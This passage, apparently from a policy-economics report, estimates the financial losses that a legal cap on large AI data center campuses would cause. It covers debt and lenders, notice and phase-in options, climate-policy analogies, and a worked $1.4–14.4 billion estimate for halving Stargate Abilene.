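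A SpaceX subsidiary made those deals, so the estimator has to check whether SpaceX guarantees the subsidiary's payments. If it does, SpaceX's shareholders would bear the loss unless the whole company failed. Otherwise, the subsidiary could default and leave its financiers with chips that might be worth less than the debt.

The contract with Anthropic is the largest known source of income from the sites. SpaceX's prospectus confirms that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a lower fee in the first two months. At the full rate, payments from July 2026 to May 2029 would total about $44 billion. But the prospectus also confirms that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying for about three more months, or $3.75 billion.

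Treating the full $44 billion as certain would exaggerate both the value of the campus and the damage from a cap. The estimator has to consider how long Anthropic would have stayed without a cap. It might well have stayed for the full term if computing were scarce, but the contract does not require it to.

SpaceX could also use the notice clause. The prospectus describes being able to take capacity back for its own projects as an advantage of the arrangement. If Colossus 2 were capped, SpaceX could end the contract and keep the permitted computing for its own Grok models. Anthropic would then have to find replacement capacity while other customers of capped sites were also looking. An estimate based on SpaceX's assets would not include Anthropic's cost of doing so.

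SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic instead. In the first quarter of 2026, before the contract began, its AI business lost $609 million before interest, tax and depreciation, by the company's own measure. Anthropic's full payments come to $3.75 billion a quarter. If Anthropic left, SpaceX's other income would protect lenders, since Starlink, its satellite internet business, earned about $2.1 billion on the same measure.

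### How much debt there is and who holds it

Published totals for AI debt measure different things and overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The figures below come from Van Nieuwerburgh, the Chicago Booth business school, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lease commitments of the big hyperscalers, early 2026 | $970 billion, including $660 billion not yet on their balance sheets |
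| Private credit in data centers, March 2026 | $200 billion to $250 billion |
| Loans to specialist computing companies secured on GPUs and other assets, 2026 | about $35 billion |
| Oracle's bonds in a major US index, July 2026 | $117 billion |
| Debt needed for hyperscalers' additional computing, 2025 to 2028 (forecast) | about $1.15 trillion |

Most of the $660 billion is for leases that have not started, so the tenant of an unfinished campus may already owe years of future rent on a hall that a cap would prevent from operating. The lease total is probably out of date, because by November 2026 Dubitsky put Oracle's binding leases and equipment orders alone at $300 billion, on top of $135 billion of debt.

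The hyperscalers are borrowing because their spending has outgrown the cash their businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The hyperscalers' own money goes mainly into chips, while outside lenders pay for most of the buildings and power equipment. Debt on the buildings and power equipment therefore often reaches 70 to 80 percent of their value, even where the tenant has borrowed little.

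Under this division of funding, if a campus were capped, the technology companies' shareholders would bear much of the loss on chips, and lenders would be exposed mainly to the dark halls. The division is becoming less clear as more companies borrow against chips. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease, according to Chicago Booth. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, a chip supplier, supports the arrangement. A supplier's support can protect lenders, but a cap that reduced demand for chips would hurt both the supplier and its customer.

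Pimco, a large bond manager, bought nearly $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds. According to Schmedders, CoreWeave's lenders include a Canadian pension manager, funds run by Blackstone and Carlyle, and a Fidelity mutual fund that holds about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the five largest private credit lenders hold 60 to 70 percent of that market. Much of the money they manage belongs to pension savers, insurance customers and wealthy individuals. Current bondholders are hard to identify because investors can resell the bonds without announcing it publicly.

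Some loans also outlast the income that supports them. One CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Even if every customer honoured its contract after a cap, the lenders would depend on new contracts for roughly the last two years of payments.

### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

Investors became more cautious about this debt during 2026, which affects how much loss each company could absorb. On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest grade above junk. Stanciuc reports that Oracle spent nearly $24 billion more than it took in during the year to May, and that S&P expected the gap to widen to $42 billion. About half of Oracle's contracted future revenue depended on OpenAI.

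The rating agencies disagree about how weak Oracle is. Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported that on 2 November Moody's kept its rating at Baa2, one notch higher than S&P's, with a negative outlook. Oracle was planning to sell another $10 billion of bonds at the time, so it could apparently still borrow. But the price of insuring its debt against default had risen fivefold in a year. By Dubitsky's figures, protecting $100 million of Oracle debt cost about $3 million a year in mid-November.

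A cap on Abilene could push Oracle's credit rating into junk. Many bond funds cannot hold junk debt under their own rules, so a downgrade could force them to sell. The price of all $117 billion of Oracle's bonds would fall, and that total is far more than Oracle has invested in one campus. Most of the drop would be a paper loss, which bondholders would recover if Oracle eventually paid in full.

Meta is in a much stronger position. S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- on 30 October but changed the outlook from stable to negative. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Meta's leverage, a measure of debt relative to earnings, could pass the limit for that rating as early as 2027, largely because of its data center leases. S&P expects that from 2026 to 2028 Meta will spend $132 billion more than it takes in. Meta says its AI investments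 are already producing returns.

Even so, Meta could probably pay the $12 billion in the Hyperion example, which is less than a tenth of S&P's forecast for Meta's capital spending in 2026. S&P also changed its outlook on the Hyperion bonds and on $12.5 billion of bonds for another Meta campus, in El Paso, Texas. A lender holding both sets of bonds relies on Meta for both, even though they are secured by different buildings.

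By late October, Pimco had sold about half of its Hyperion bonds and half of a $10 billion investment in an Oracle data center, both at a profit. Prices fell afterwards as companies issued more debt. A buyer who paid 110 cents on the dollar for a Hyperion bond could lose money if the price fell, even if Meta paid all its rent. That loss would appear in a fund's accounts long before any loss on the campus.

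Refinancing had become a smaller worry by 2026. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article in the real estate investment magazine PREA Quarterly, described how long-dated bond sales like Hyperion's had delayed when borrowers would need new loans. A cap would therefore force fewer borrowers to find new lenders at once. The article still described two other risks, dependence on a few tenants and chips that lose value faster than their leases run down.

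### Could the losses spread?

The European Central Bank (ECB) warned twice in 2026 about AI debt. The first warning accompanied its May *Financial Stability Review*, which included a study of stress in private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds instead of banks. The Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that the study simulated a severe shock to these markets and found limited direct losses for euro area financial institutions. The ECB was more concerned about what could happen if these institutions' exposure kept growing quickly and AI income then fell short of expectations.

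The ECB also explained why private credit differs from the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. As Ara summarises the report, private credit funds borrow little, and most of their funding is long-term, so investors cannot all withdraw at once. Euro-area banks also have less at stake than they had in American subprime lending. But many of the projects these funds lend to carry far more debt than the funds do. With 90 percent of Hyperion financed by debt, a fall of just over a tenth in its value would eliminate the owners' investment if Meta's guarantee did not pay out.

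By November, according to Schmedders, the ECB was warning more broadly that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together, so a loss of confidence could reduce the value of several investments at once. He adds that this could happen without a default if a few large customers cut their spending plans.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it would be "premature to conclude" that AI infrastructure poses a systemic risk like that of past credit booms, and asks instead under what conditions it could. But he finds that listed data center landlords have become more exposed to general downturns. When the stock market fell 10 percent, their shares used to fall about 5 percent, but now they fall about 10 percent.

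These views are compatible because the ECB's May study measured direct losses, while its later warning was about investors reacting to each other. The direct losses from a facility cap look manageable. Halving the five largest known sites would cost roughly $24 billion to $46 billion if their equipment were two years old. This estimate uses the earlier results for displaced chips and dark halls and leaves out power contracts. Companies supplying the AI boom lost about a hundred times as much, $4.2 trillion, in stock market value between June and mid-November.

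That comparison has limits, because shareholders can absorb large losses without causing a default, while a smaller loss can bankrupt a financing vehicle funded 90 percent by debt. Share prices would also fall by more than the stranded value if investors had been counting on future campuses that the cap ruled out.

### Why a cap on several sites differs from one default

When a single tenant defaults, the campus can still run at full capacity, so the landlord can look for another tenant, and a lender that takes over the property can sell it to a buyer who will use that capacity. A cap would apply to every later owner, so a lender that took over the campus would get an asset that had already lost value.

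A cap also weakens the protection lenders get from spreading their loans across campuses. Suppose a fund lends $1 billion to each of ten campuses. If one tenant defaults and the fund recovers 60 percent of that loan, it loses $400 million, or 4 percent of the total it lent. If a cap causes the same loss at six campuses, the fund loses $2.4 billion, or 24 percent. Guarantees may also come due at the same time.

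In other ways a cap is less damaging than a default. A tenant that defaults can't or won't pay, but after a cap Amazon or Microsoft could still pay its debts. It might owe full rent on idle halls for years, in which case the landlord's lenders would lose nothing. A cap would also make computing scarcer and so raise the income of smaller sites. A lender with loans to both large and small sites might lose on the large ones while its other loans became safer.

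The five largest known campuses have five different chip owners, so a cap on those sites alone would spread most of the first losses across separate balance sheets. Of the four hyperscalers in that group, Oracle has the lowest credit rating. A lower cap would reach more leased sites owned by heavily indebted vehicles, and more of them would depend on the same tenants. Anyone estimating losses across several campuses should therefore add up each tenant's and guarantor's obligations before deciding how much the lenders would recover. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion might be worth its full amount if Meta had to pay only that one, but less if it also had to cover losses at El Paso and its own campuses in the same year.

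## How notice, phase-in and unfinished construction change the loss

The estimates so far are mostly for a cap imposed without warning on a finished site. Advance warning can greatly reduce the loss at a single campus, because most of the money is in short-lived equipment. Across the industry, however, a delay can increase the loss, because companies keep building in the meantime.

In this example, the model campus has one gigawatt of IT power, and on the day it opens a government announces a cap that will close all of it. The table gives the book value remaining at closure, in billions of dollars, on the same five-year and 20-year schedules as before.

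| Cap takes effect | Computing equipment | Facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $26.0 | $12.0 | $38.0 |
| After two years | $15.6 | $10.8 | $26.4 |
| After five years | $0 | $9.0 | $9.0 |

A cap that halved the site would put half of each figure at risk, though the owner could recover part of that by moving the chips or leasing out the halls.

The figures hold only if nobody buys replacement chips after the announcement. An owner that replaced a fifth of its chips every year would have $19.4 billion to $24.6 billion on its books after five years instead of $9 billion. An owner that replaced all its chips just before the cap would have $35 billion.

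Some owners would keep buying chips for a while after a cap was announced. The H100 that Zeoli followed paid for itself in roughly 17 months. At that rate, a buyer with two years' notice would make a profit even if the chip became worthless on the day of the cap. The chip would still have a book value on that day, but its buyer would have known the date when buying it, so an estimator should list equipment bought after the announcement separately and leave it out of the stranded value.

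A cap that tightens in steps can also avoid stranding investment in chips. Suppose a five-year-old campus holds five equal batches of chips, bought a year apart. Closing it at once would strand $10.4 billion of investment in equipment and $9 billion in the facility. If the limit instead fell each year by a fifth of the site's original capacity, the owner could switch off each batch at the end of its depreciation schedule and buy no more. That would strand no equipment and reduce the loss on the facility to $7.8 billion.

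### Letting installed chips run

A government could also let every installed chip keep running but forbid the owner to replace it. At a new campus, the chips would earn money for as long as they were worth running, so the loss on them would be close to zero, compared with up to $26 billion if the campus closed at once. The owner would lose the use of the halls once the chips were retired. If that happened after five years, the facility would still have $9 billion of book value, worth about $6.4 billion on the opening day at a 7 percent discount rate. The halls could lose some value sooner, because an owner short of power might have wanted to install faster chips before the old ones wore out.

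Economists have compared similar choices in climate policy. *Instrument Choice and Stranded Assets in the Transition to Clean Capital* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, working paper 2017, journal version 2020) models an economy with clean and polluting equipment. Owners cannot convert one into the other, so polluting equipment disappears only by wearing out.

| Climate policy in the model | What happens to owners of polluting equipment | Closest rule for a campus |
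|---|---|---|
| Full carbon price at once | Some equipment can fall idle, and owners lose its value | Cap that takes effect at once |
| Carbon price that rises in stages | Equipment can keep running, but income drops | Cap that tightens in steps |
| Standards for new equipment only | Equipment keeps running and owners keep their income | Ban on replacing chips |

The immediate carbon price costs society least over the whole transition, while standards for new equipment cost more but spare existing owners. An early version of the work, Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's *How capital-based instruments facilitate the transition toward a low-carbon economy* (2013), finds that a ban on new polluting equipment can temporarily enrich owners of existing polluting equipment by making that equipment scarce. A ban on replacing chips could similarly enrich owners of existing chips if it covered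 enough of the market.

The 2013 version also identifies when such a rule fails. If the stock of polluting equipment has grown so large that ordinary wear cannot bring emissions down in time, the government can meet its target only by idling equipment that still works. The same problem would arise at a campus if a government wanted to reduce computing there within months, because chips break too rarely for a ban on replacing them to achieve that.

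A no-replacement rule would also give owners a reason to run old chips longer than planned. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) describes a similar response at American power plants. Clean-air rules in the 1970s set strict standards for new plants and left old ones alone, so owners extended the lives of their old boilers and sulfur pollution fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. A government that used a no-replacement rule would probably need to add a final shutdown date and define how much repair counts as replacement.

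### How much each year of delay adds

Installed chips lose value while a government considers a cap, but owners also add new ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the sites with the largest planned IT power.

| Campus | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,925 | 2028 |
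| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 | 2027 |

We can estimate what delay adds by subtracting the limit from each site's IT power, now and on completion, and multiplying the excess by $38 billion per gigawatt. For the next table, we assume that the last of these sites opens in the second half of 2028, and we count Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta at their present size.

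| Limit on IT power | Above the limit in late November 2026 | Above the limit when the five sites are finished | Added per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 283 MW, $11 billion | 4,101 MW, $156 billion | $70 billion to $92 billion |
| 500 MW | 1,919 MW, $73 billion | 7,237 MW, $275 billion | $97 billion to $128 billion |

These are purchase costs, so the stranded value would be lower. But depreciation offsets little of the growth. At the higher limit, the 283 megawatts already above it lose about $1.6 billion of book value in a year, while owners add at least $70 billion of new investment.

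The estimate could be too high, because projects run late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027. A year later, the forecast was the second quarter of 2028. The article also forecast that Prometheus would reach a gigawatt of facility power in May 2026 and Abilene in July. Abilene got there around November, and Prometheus was still at roughly 800 megawatts at the end of that month.

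On the other hand, the table leaves out some large projects, such as QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which is not among the five largest campuses by planned power. Epoch AI expects it to hold 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, almost as many as Hyperion, so it would probably exceed both limits.

Extrapolating the past trend is less reliable than listing projects. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. A 3.3-fold increase would take the record from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 to 4.9 million a year later, compared with 3.5 million based on the project list. The list also suggests that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so a cap at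 Colossus 2's present size would restrict hardly any running equipment until then, although it would affect unfinished work.

A single site can cross a limit within weeks. In its chart of 6 November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts, below a 1,000-megawatt limit. By the end of the month, the figure was 1,246 megawatts. If the increase came from new equipment rather than a revised estimate, that equipment cost about $11 billion.

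These sums grow only while companies expect to be able to use what they build. *Capital Adjustment Costs and Stranded Assets in an Optimal Energy Transition* (Burda, Goeth and Zessner-Spitzenberg, 2025) estimates the effect of that expectation in a model of the European economy. If the government immediately adopts the best policy for limiting warming to 1.5°C, fossil-fuel equipment worth about 1.5 percent of a year's GDP is stranded. If it waits up to 12 years but everyone knows the policy is coming, the loss is around 2.5 percent. If the policy comes as a surprise after 12 years, the loss is about 10 percent.

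The model assumes that investors either fully believe the announcement or expect no change, while real investors would be somewhere in between. The result also depends on the cost of converting equipment to other uses. If that cost is low, immediate action strands nothing. By analogy, credible notice should matter more for halls, which can't be moved, than for chips that can run at another site. A government worried about stranded investment therefore has good reason to announce the limit early, even if it gives owners several years to comply.

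### Rushing to beat a deadline

An announcement can also encourage the activity it is meant to restrict. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox". In *Public policies against global warming* (2008), he argued that owners of oil, coal and gas would sell faster if they expected climate policy to become stricter.

Suppose an oil company can earn a profit of $100 on a barrel today or $105 next year. If the interest rate is 5 percent, it has no reason to prefer either date. A permanent 10 percent tax on that profit reduces the two sums to $90 and $94.50, which leaves the choice unchanged. If the tax starts next year, the company compares $100 now with $94.50 later, and sells now. A tax that rises over time can therefore increase emissions in the early years. Sinn noted that extraction costs weaken this effect when the tax is on the sale price instead of the profit.

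The evidence that prices react this way is fairly good. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, used a market in which people bet on whether the Waxman-Markey climate bill would pass the US Congress in 2009 and 2010. Oil futures fell on days when the odds rose, most of all for distant delivery dates. They calculate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2 percent, though nobody could observe this because the bill never passed.

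Di Maria and colleagues studied a law that did pass. In November 1990, the United States announced limits on sulfur pollution that would apply to the dirtiest coal plants from January 1995. Coal prices fell in the meantime, as Sinn's theory predicts, but the affected plants as a group did not burn detectably more coal. Those with more freedom to buy on the open market did. The plants also did not switch to dirtier coal. Most bought their coal under long contracts, and state regulators controlled much of what they did.

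Unlike an oil field, a campus has to be paid for before it earns anything. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, find that climate policy discourages investment in long-lived polluting plant, which adds to the early fall in emissions. A firm date for switching off a campus would probably discourage new halls in the same way. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. At that pace, a developer who started building on the day of a five-year notice would have 1.4 to 4 years of full operation. That might be long enough to pay for chips, but it is short for buildings meant to last 20 years or more.

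An exemption for whatever is running by a certain date would have the opposite effect, because it would reward owners for finishing early. Norman and Schlenker cite a 2018 study by Merrill that found oil companies similarly sped up investment in wells after climate bills emerged from committee in Congress. If owners also expected compensation for everything they had installed, they would have even less reason to hold back.

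The length of the notice limits what owners could finish. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days between completing a building's roof and starting operations. Six months' notice would therefore give an owner time to fit out halls that already had roofs, but probably not to build new ones. Chips are faster to install. Computing per watt at the largest sites has doubled about every two years, so an owner that replaced two-year-old chips just before a ban on replacing them took effect could roughly double the computing it could keep under the ban.

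### What would blunt a rush

The simplest defence is to exempt only equipment that was running on a fixed date before the law takes effect, such as the day the bill was introduced or the day of the first official proposal. Buying more after that date would then earn no exemption.

A cut-off of this kind puts the largest losses on owners who were in the middle of building, and gives companies that had already built large sites a lasting advantage over their rivals. If the bill then failed, developers would have delayed useful projects for nothing. Regulators would also need the owners' records, because outsiders cannot date equipment precisely enough. Epoch AI expects its opening dates for the record-holding sites to be within three months of the truth 80 percent of the time, and it allows six months for other sites.

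Requiring approval for large purchases during the notice period could also help. Di Maria and colleagues found that where state regulators had to approve power companies' plans for the sulfur limits in advance, the companies bought cleaner coal before the deadline. However, the regulator would need enough staff to judge each request, and the reviews would delay projects that would have complied anyway.

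Sinn's remedies include charges that do not rise over time. A flat yearly fee on each megawatt above the limit, starting on the day of the announcement, would reduce the profit from rushing. Sinn doubted that governments could commit to keeping such charges flat, and if owners expected the fee to rise, part of the incentive to rush would return. A legislature could also rule out compensation for anything bought after the announcement, which would cost the government nothing unless a court overturned the rule.

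### Sites half built

At an unfinished site, the owner has to decide whether to complete the work. The money already spent is sunk, so finishing makes sense only if:

Value when finished under the cap − cost to finish > sale value of the unfinished site

Suppose the buildings and power equipment for a one-gigawatt campus cost $12 billion, and the owner has spent $7 billion of it. Without a cap, the finished facility would be worth its cost, so the unfinished site would be worth $7 billion. If the owner stopped now, it could sell the site and equipment for $1 billion. Finishing is therefore worthwhile if the facility would be worth more than $6 billion under the cap.

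| Value when finished under the cap | Best choice | What the owner keeps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | Finish | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| $4 billion | Sell unfinished | $1 billion | $6 billion |

In the second case, finishing would leave the owner $1 billion worse off than abandoning the project and recovering nothing. The owner would still lose less than the $7 billion spent, because it can sell some of the equipment.

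An estimate of the loss at an unfinished site should count the chips separately from construction. At the four Abilene buildings that workers were still fitting out in late July 2026, computing equipment would have added about $10.7 billion to the $4.9 billion for construction. If a cap had stopped work then, the developer could not have moved the buildings, but Oracle could have sent undelivered chips to another site, or cancelled the order if its contract allowed.

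A pause of unknown length is harder to value than a permanent ban. The owner may keep an unfinished site, hoping the rule will change, and pay for security, maintenance and interest in the meantime. At 7 percent, interest on $7 billion is $490 million a year. The Senate's proposed moratorium would create this problem because it has no end date.

### Spain's abandoned reactors

Spain stopped work on several partly built nuclear reactors in 1984 and took ten years to decide what to do with them. The table uses dates and capacities from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, and construction progress from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain*.

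| Reactors | Capacity | Construction began | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemóniz 1 and 2 | 883 MW each | March 1974 | Ready to run |
| Valdecaballeros 1 and 2 | 939 MW each | August 1979 | 70 and 60 percent |

The moratorium also ended a fifth project, Trillo 2, which was at a much earlier stage. Accounts of Lemóniz differ slightly. *Spain's Nuclear History*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes a reactor there as 90 percent complete.

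If spending had kept pace with construction, finishing the Valdecaballeros reactors would have cost 30 to 40 percent of their full price, and finishing Lemóniz at most 10 percent. On cost alone, finishing Lemóniz made sense unless the completed reactors would have been worth very little. They may have been worth less than their owners had planned, since Fundación Renovables' *The Future of Nuclear Energy in Spain* (2025) describes Spain's nuclear fleet as oversized. A moderate fall in the value of electricity could have been enough to make Valdecaballeros cheaper to abandon than to finish.

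The halt became permanent only with a law of December 1994, according to the Spanish regulator CNMC. La Marea's *España aún debe más de 184 millones de euros por la moratoria* (2015) puts the compensation owed to the reactors' owners at €4.383 billion, or about €1.2 million per megawatt for the four main reactors. By the time payments ended in 2015, electricity customers had paid more than €5.7 billion through a charge on their bills. The extra €1.3 billion was presumably mostly interest, since the payments took about 20 years.

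The companies did not have to wait that long for their money. *Nuclear moratorium in Spain* explains that in 1996 the government set up a fund that took over all their rights to compensation. Such a fund typically raises money from investors, pays the companies in advance and repays the investors from the charge on customers' bills. Nuclear Engineering International credits the arrangement with helping the utilities cut their long-term debt from 2.8 trillion pesetas (about $17 billion) in 1995 to 2.2 trillion in 1998.

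The €4.383 billion promised to the owners could be more or less than the reactors' stranded value. Measuring that value would require estimating what the reactors would have earned, then subtracting the cost of finishing them and whatever the owners recovered from the sites.

An American state could use the same method for a utility's unfinished power plants, such as those Entergy plans for Hyperion, because the state's regulator can add a charge to customers' bills. Oracle and Meta have no regulated customers whom a state could charge for empty computing halls. If a government chose to compensate the two companies, the money would probably have to come from taxpayers or a levy on the AI industry.

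## A full estimate for one campus: Stargate Abilene cut by half

Suppose a law limits Stargate Abilene to 412 megawatts of IT power from 1 January 2027, half of the 824 megawatts it has now, and takes effect without notice. Nobody has proposed this cap. We estimate that it would cause a loss of between $1.4 billion and $14.4 billion, with a central estimate of $7.7 billion. The range is wide mainly because the loss depends on what the law lets the owners do with the equipment above the limit.

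### What the closed half cost

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 412 megawatts cost about $15.6 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $10.7 billion of that and construction for $4.9 billion.

Oracle's delivery figures support the estimate of how much equipment is on site. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes an Oracle executive as saying that the company delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That makes about 200,000 over the two quarters, roughly when Buildings 3 to 6 were filling up. Divided among those four buildings, the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of 50,000 accelerators per building.

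The construction cost is less certain. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis advised Blue Owl, a part owner of the campus. The firm's *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) describes a $3.4 billion joint venture for Buildings 1 and 2, the first 206 megawatts, and mentions 300 megawatts of on-site power. That much gas power would cost $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion at the cost per kilowatt of Entergy's new plants in Louisiana. Deducting it leaves $2.7 billion to $3.0 billion for the two buildings, not far above the $2.5 billion that Epoch AI's rate gives.

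The gap is wider for the whole campus. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) puts the venture at $15 billion for all eight buildings and the power plant. If all of that money went to construction, the four oldest buildings would have cost about $7.3 billion instead of $4.9 billion. Interest and reserves probably explain much of the difference, so we keep the lower figure, but using the owners' accounts could raise the estimated value at risk by as much as $2.2 billion.

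### What the closed half is worth on the day of the cap

The owners would choose which buildings to close, and the obvious choice is the four that opened first, because their chips have the least value left. The table depreciates the computing equipment over five years and the construction cost over 20, counting from each building's opening date.

| Building | Age on 1 January 2027 | Computing equipment (billions) | Construction (billions) | Total (billions) |
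|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 years | $2.00 | $1.16 | $3.16 |
| 2 | 1.02 years | $2.13 | $1.17 | $3.30 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.61 years | $4.70 | $2.40 | $7.10 |
| Total | | $8.83 | $4.73 | $13.56 |

Closing the four newest buildings instead would put $15.1 billion at risk, or $1.5 billion more.

We use book value as a stand-in for what the buildings would have earned. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is not public, so we check this against prices elsewhere. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from company filings that five-year contracts for AI computing pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt. Suppose the four buildings earned that until their chips were five years old, with running costs of about $0.3 billion a year. They would be worth between $15 billion and $28 billion, discounted at 10 percent and including the remaining value of the halls, so our $13.6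 billion is a cautious starting point.

### What the owners could still recover

**If the law only bars training,** the chips in the four buildings could still run finished models. We assume the ban would reduce the value of the chips and halls by 10 percent, a loss of $1.4 billion.

Oracle's experience with old chips supports a small discount. In the quarter it reported in September, it renewed or resold all the GPU capacity whose contracts had ended, at prices 20 percent higher than before. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old, so customers were probably not renting them to train the most advanced models. But Oracle says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, and OpenAI might pay much less for a site where it could not train such models.

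The market also weakened in the autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29 percent, from $15.50 to about $11. If a ban on training also reduced the value of the four buildings by 29 percent, the loss would be $3.9 billion.

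The price of AI services is a poor guide to the size of this discount. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that during 2026 GPU rents moved in the opposite direction to the price of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge customers to process.

**If the chips may be moved but the data halls must stay powered off,** the loss depends on where the chips go. The central estimate uses the middle case from the accelerator valuation, in which half the chips run at another site after six months and the rest sell for 40 percent of their value.

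- The chips that move have a book value of $4.42 billion. They lose $0.54 billion of it while idle, and moving them costs $0.27 billion.
- The chips that Oracle sells lose 60 percent of an equal book value, or $2.65 billion. That implies a price of about $18,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server and network.
- The halls lose $3.90 billion. Their contents and the grid connection fetch $0.82 billion, the midpoint of the earlier range for dark halls, scaled to Abilene.

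These losses total $7.4 billion.

Oracle could reinstall the chips quickly if it had space with power. It delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in about three months, twice as much as it would have to move from Abilene. Finding that space could be harder. Oracle is building another gigawatt-scale campus, Shackleford, but may already have promised the space there to customers. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling 2026) describes AI hardware already stored in warehouses for lack of electricity.

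*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that companies rarely move installed racks, and that loan agreements bar three chip-rental firms from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. An estimator would have to check whether Oracle has signed a similar agreement.

**If the owners must leave both the halls and the chips idle** and may not sell or move anything, they lose the full $13.6 billion.

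All three results assume that the four open buildings, which have a book value of $15.1 billion, keep their value. Losing a 5 percent premium for very large jobs would add about $0.8 billion to the loss. Scarcer computing could offset that, so we leave both effects out.

### Adding the power and rent that continue

The four closed buildings have about 588 megawatts of facility power. Abilene's supply contracts are not public, so we scale up the earlier example of an Indiana customer that cuts its use by 500 megawatts. The payments for unused power would be worth $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion on the day of the cap. We use the bottom of that range in the central estimate and the top in the high estimate. A ban on training alone would add no such payments, because the halls would still use their power.

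The true figure could be close to zero if someone nearby wanted the electricity. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Nears 5 GW of Contracted AI Infrastructure Capacity* lists a second Abilene campus, with 900 megawatts contracted to Microsoft. But the cap could be much tighter if the law counted both campuses as one site.

We assign no loss to the on-site gas plant. It will eventually provide backup power, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Arrington (2025), and the four open buildings would need more backup than its 300 megawatts.

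Rent affects who bears the loss on the halls but not the total loss. Abilene's rent is not public either, but borrowing costs at a similar project help estimate it. Bank of America's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026) describes a Michigan campus built for Oracle, and AllMind AI's *Oracle Data Center $16 Billion Financing Gets Over The Line* puts the interest rate on the project's bonds at 7.5 percent. Repaying $4.9 billion over 15 years at that rate would take rent of about $560 million a year.

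On 1 January 2027 Oracle would still owe about $7.9 billion of that rent on the closed buildings. Discounted at 7.5 percent, the payments are worth $4.8 billion, almost exactly the book value of the halls, so adding the rent to the loss would count the halls twice.

| Billions of dollars | Low: no training | Central: chips may move, halls dark | High: everything idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value before the cap | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
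| Loss on computing equipment | 0.9 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Loss on halls and their equipment | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Payments for unused power | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Total loss** | **1.4** | **7.7** | **14.4** |

(We calculated the totals here and below before rounding, so some columns appear to be off by $0.1 billion.)

The central estimate of the loss is about half of what the closed buildings cost. In the high estimate, the loss exceeds the buildings' book value because the owners would lose the use of everything in them and still have to pay for power.

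### Who would bear the central loss

According to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), Blue Owl, Crusoe and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure jointly own the campus. Outsiders cannot read the contracts, so the table divides the $7.7 billion under three assumptions about their terms.

| Billions of dollars | Rent and power payments continue | Both stop for the closed half | Payments continue, and OpenAI has prepaid for half of the chips |
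|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 7.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Owners of the buildings | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Lenders | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Power supplier | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first column assumes that Oracle has signed the power contract, pays full rent and receives credit for whatever the halls' contents sell for. It also assumes that OpenAI pays only for the computing it receives. Oracle would then bear the whole loss, including on buildings it does not own.

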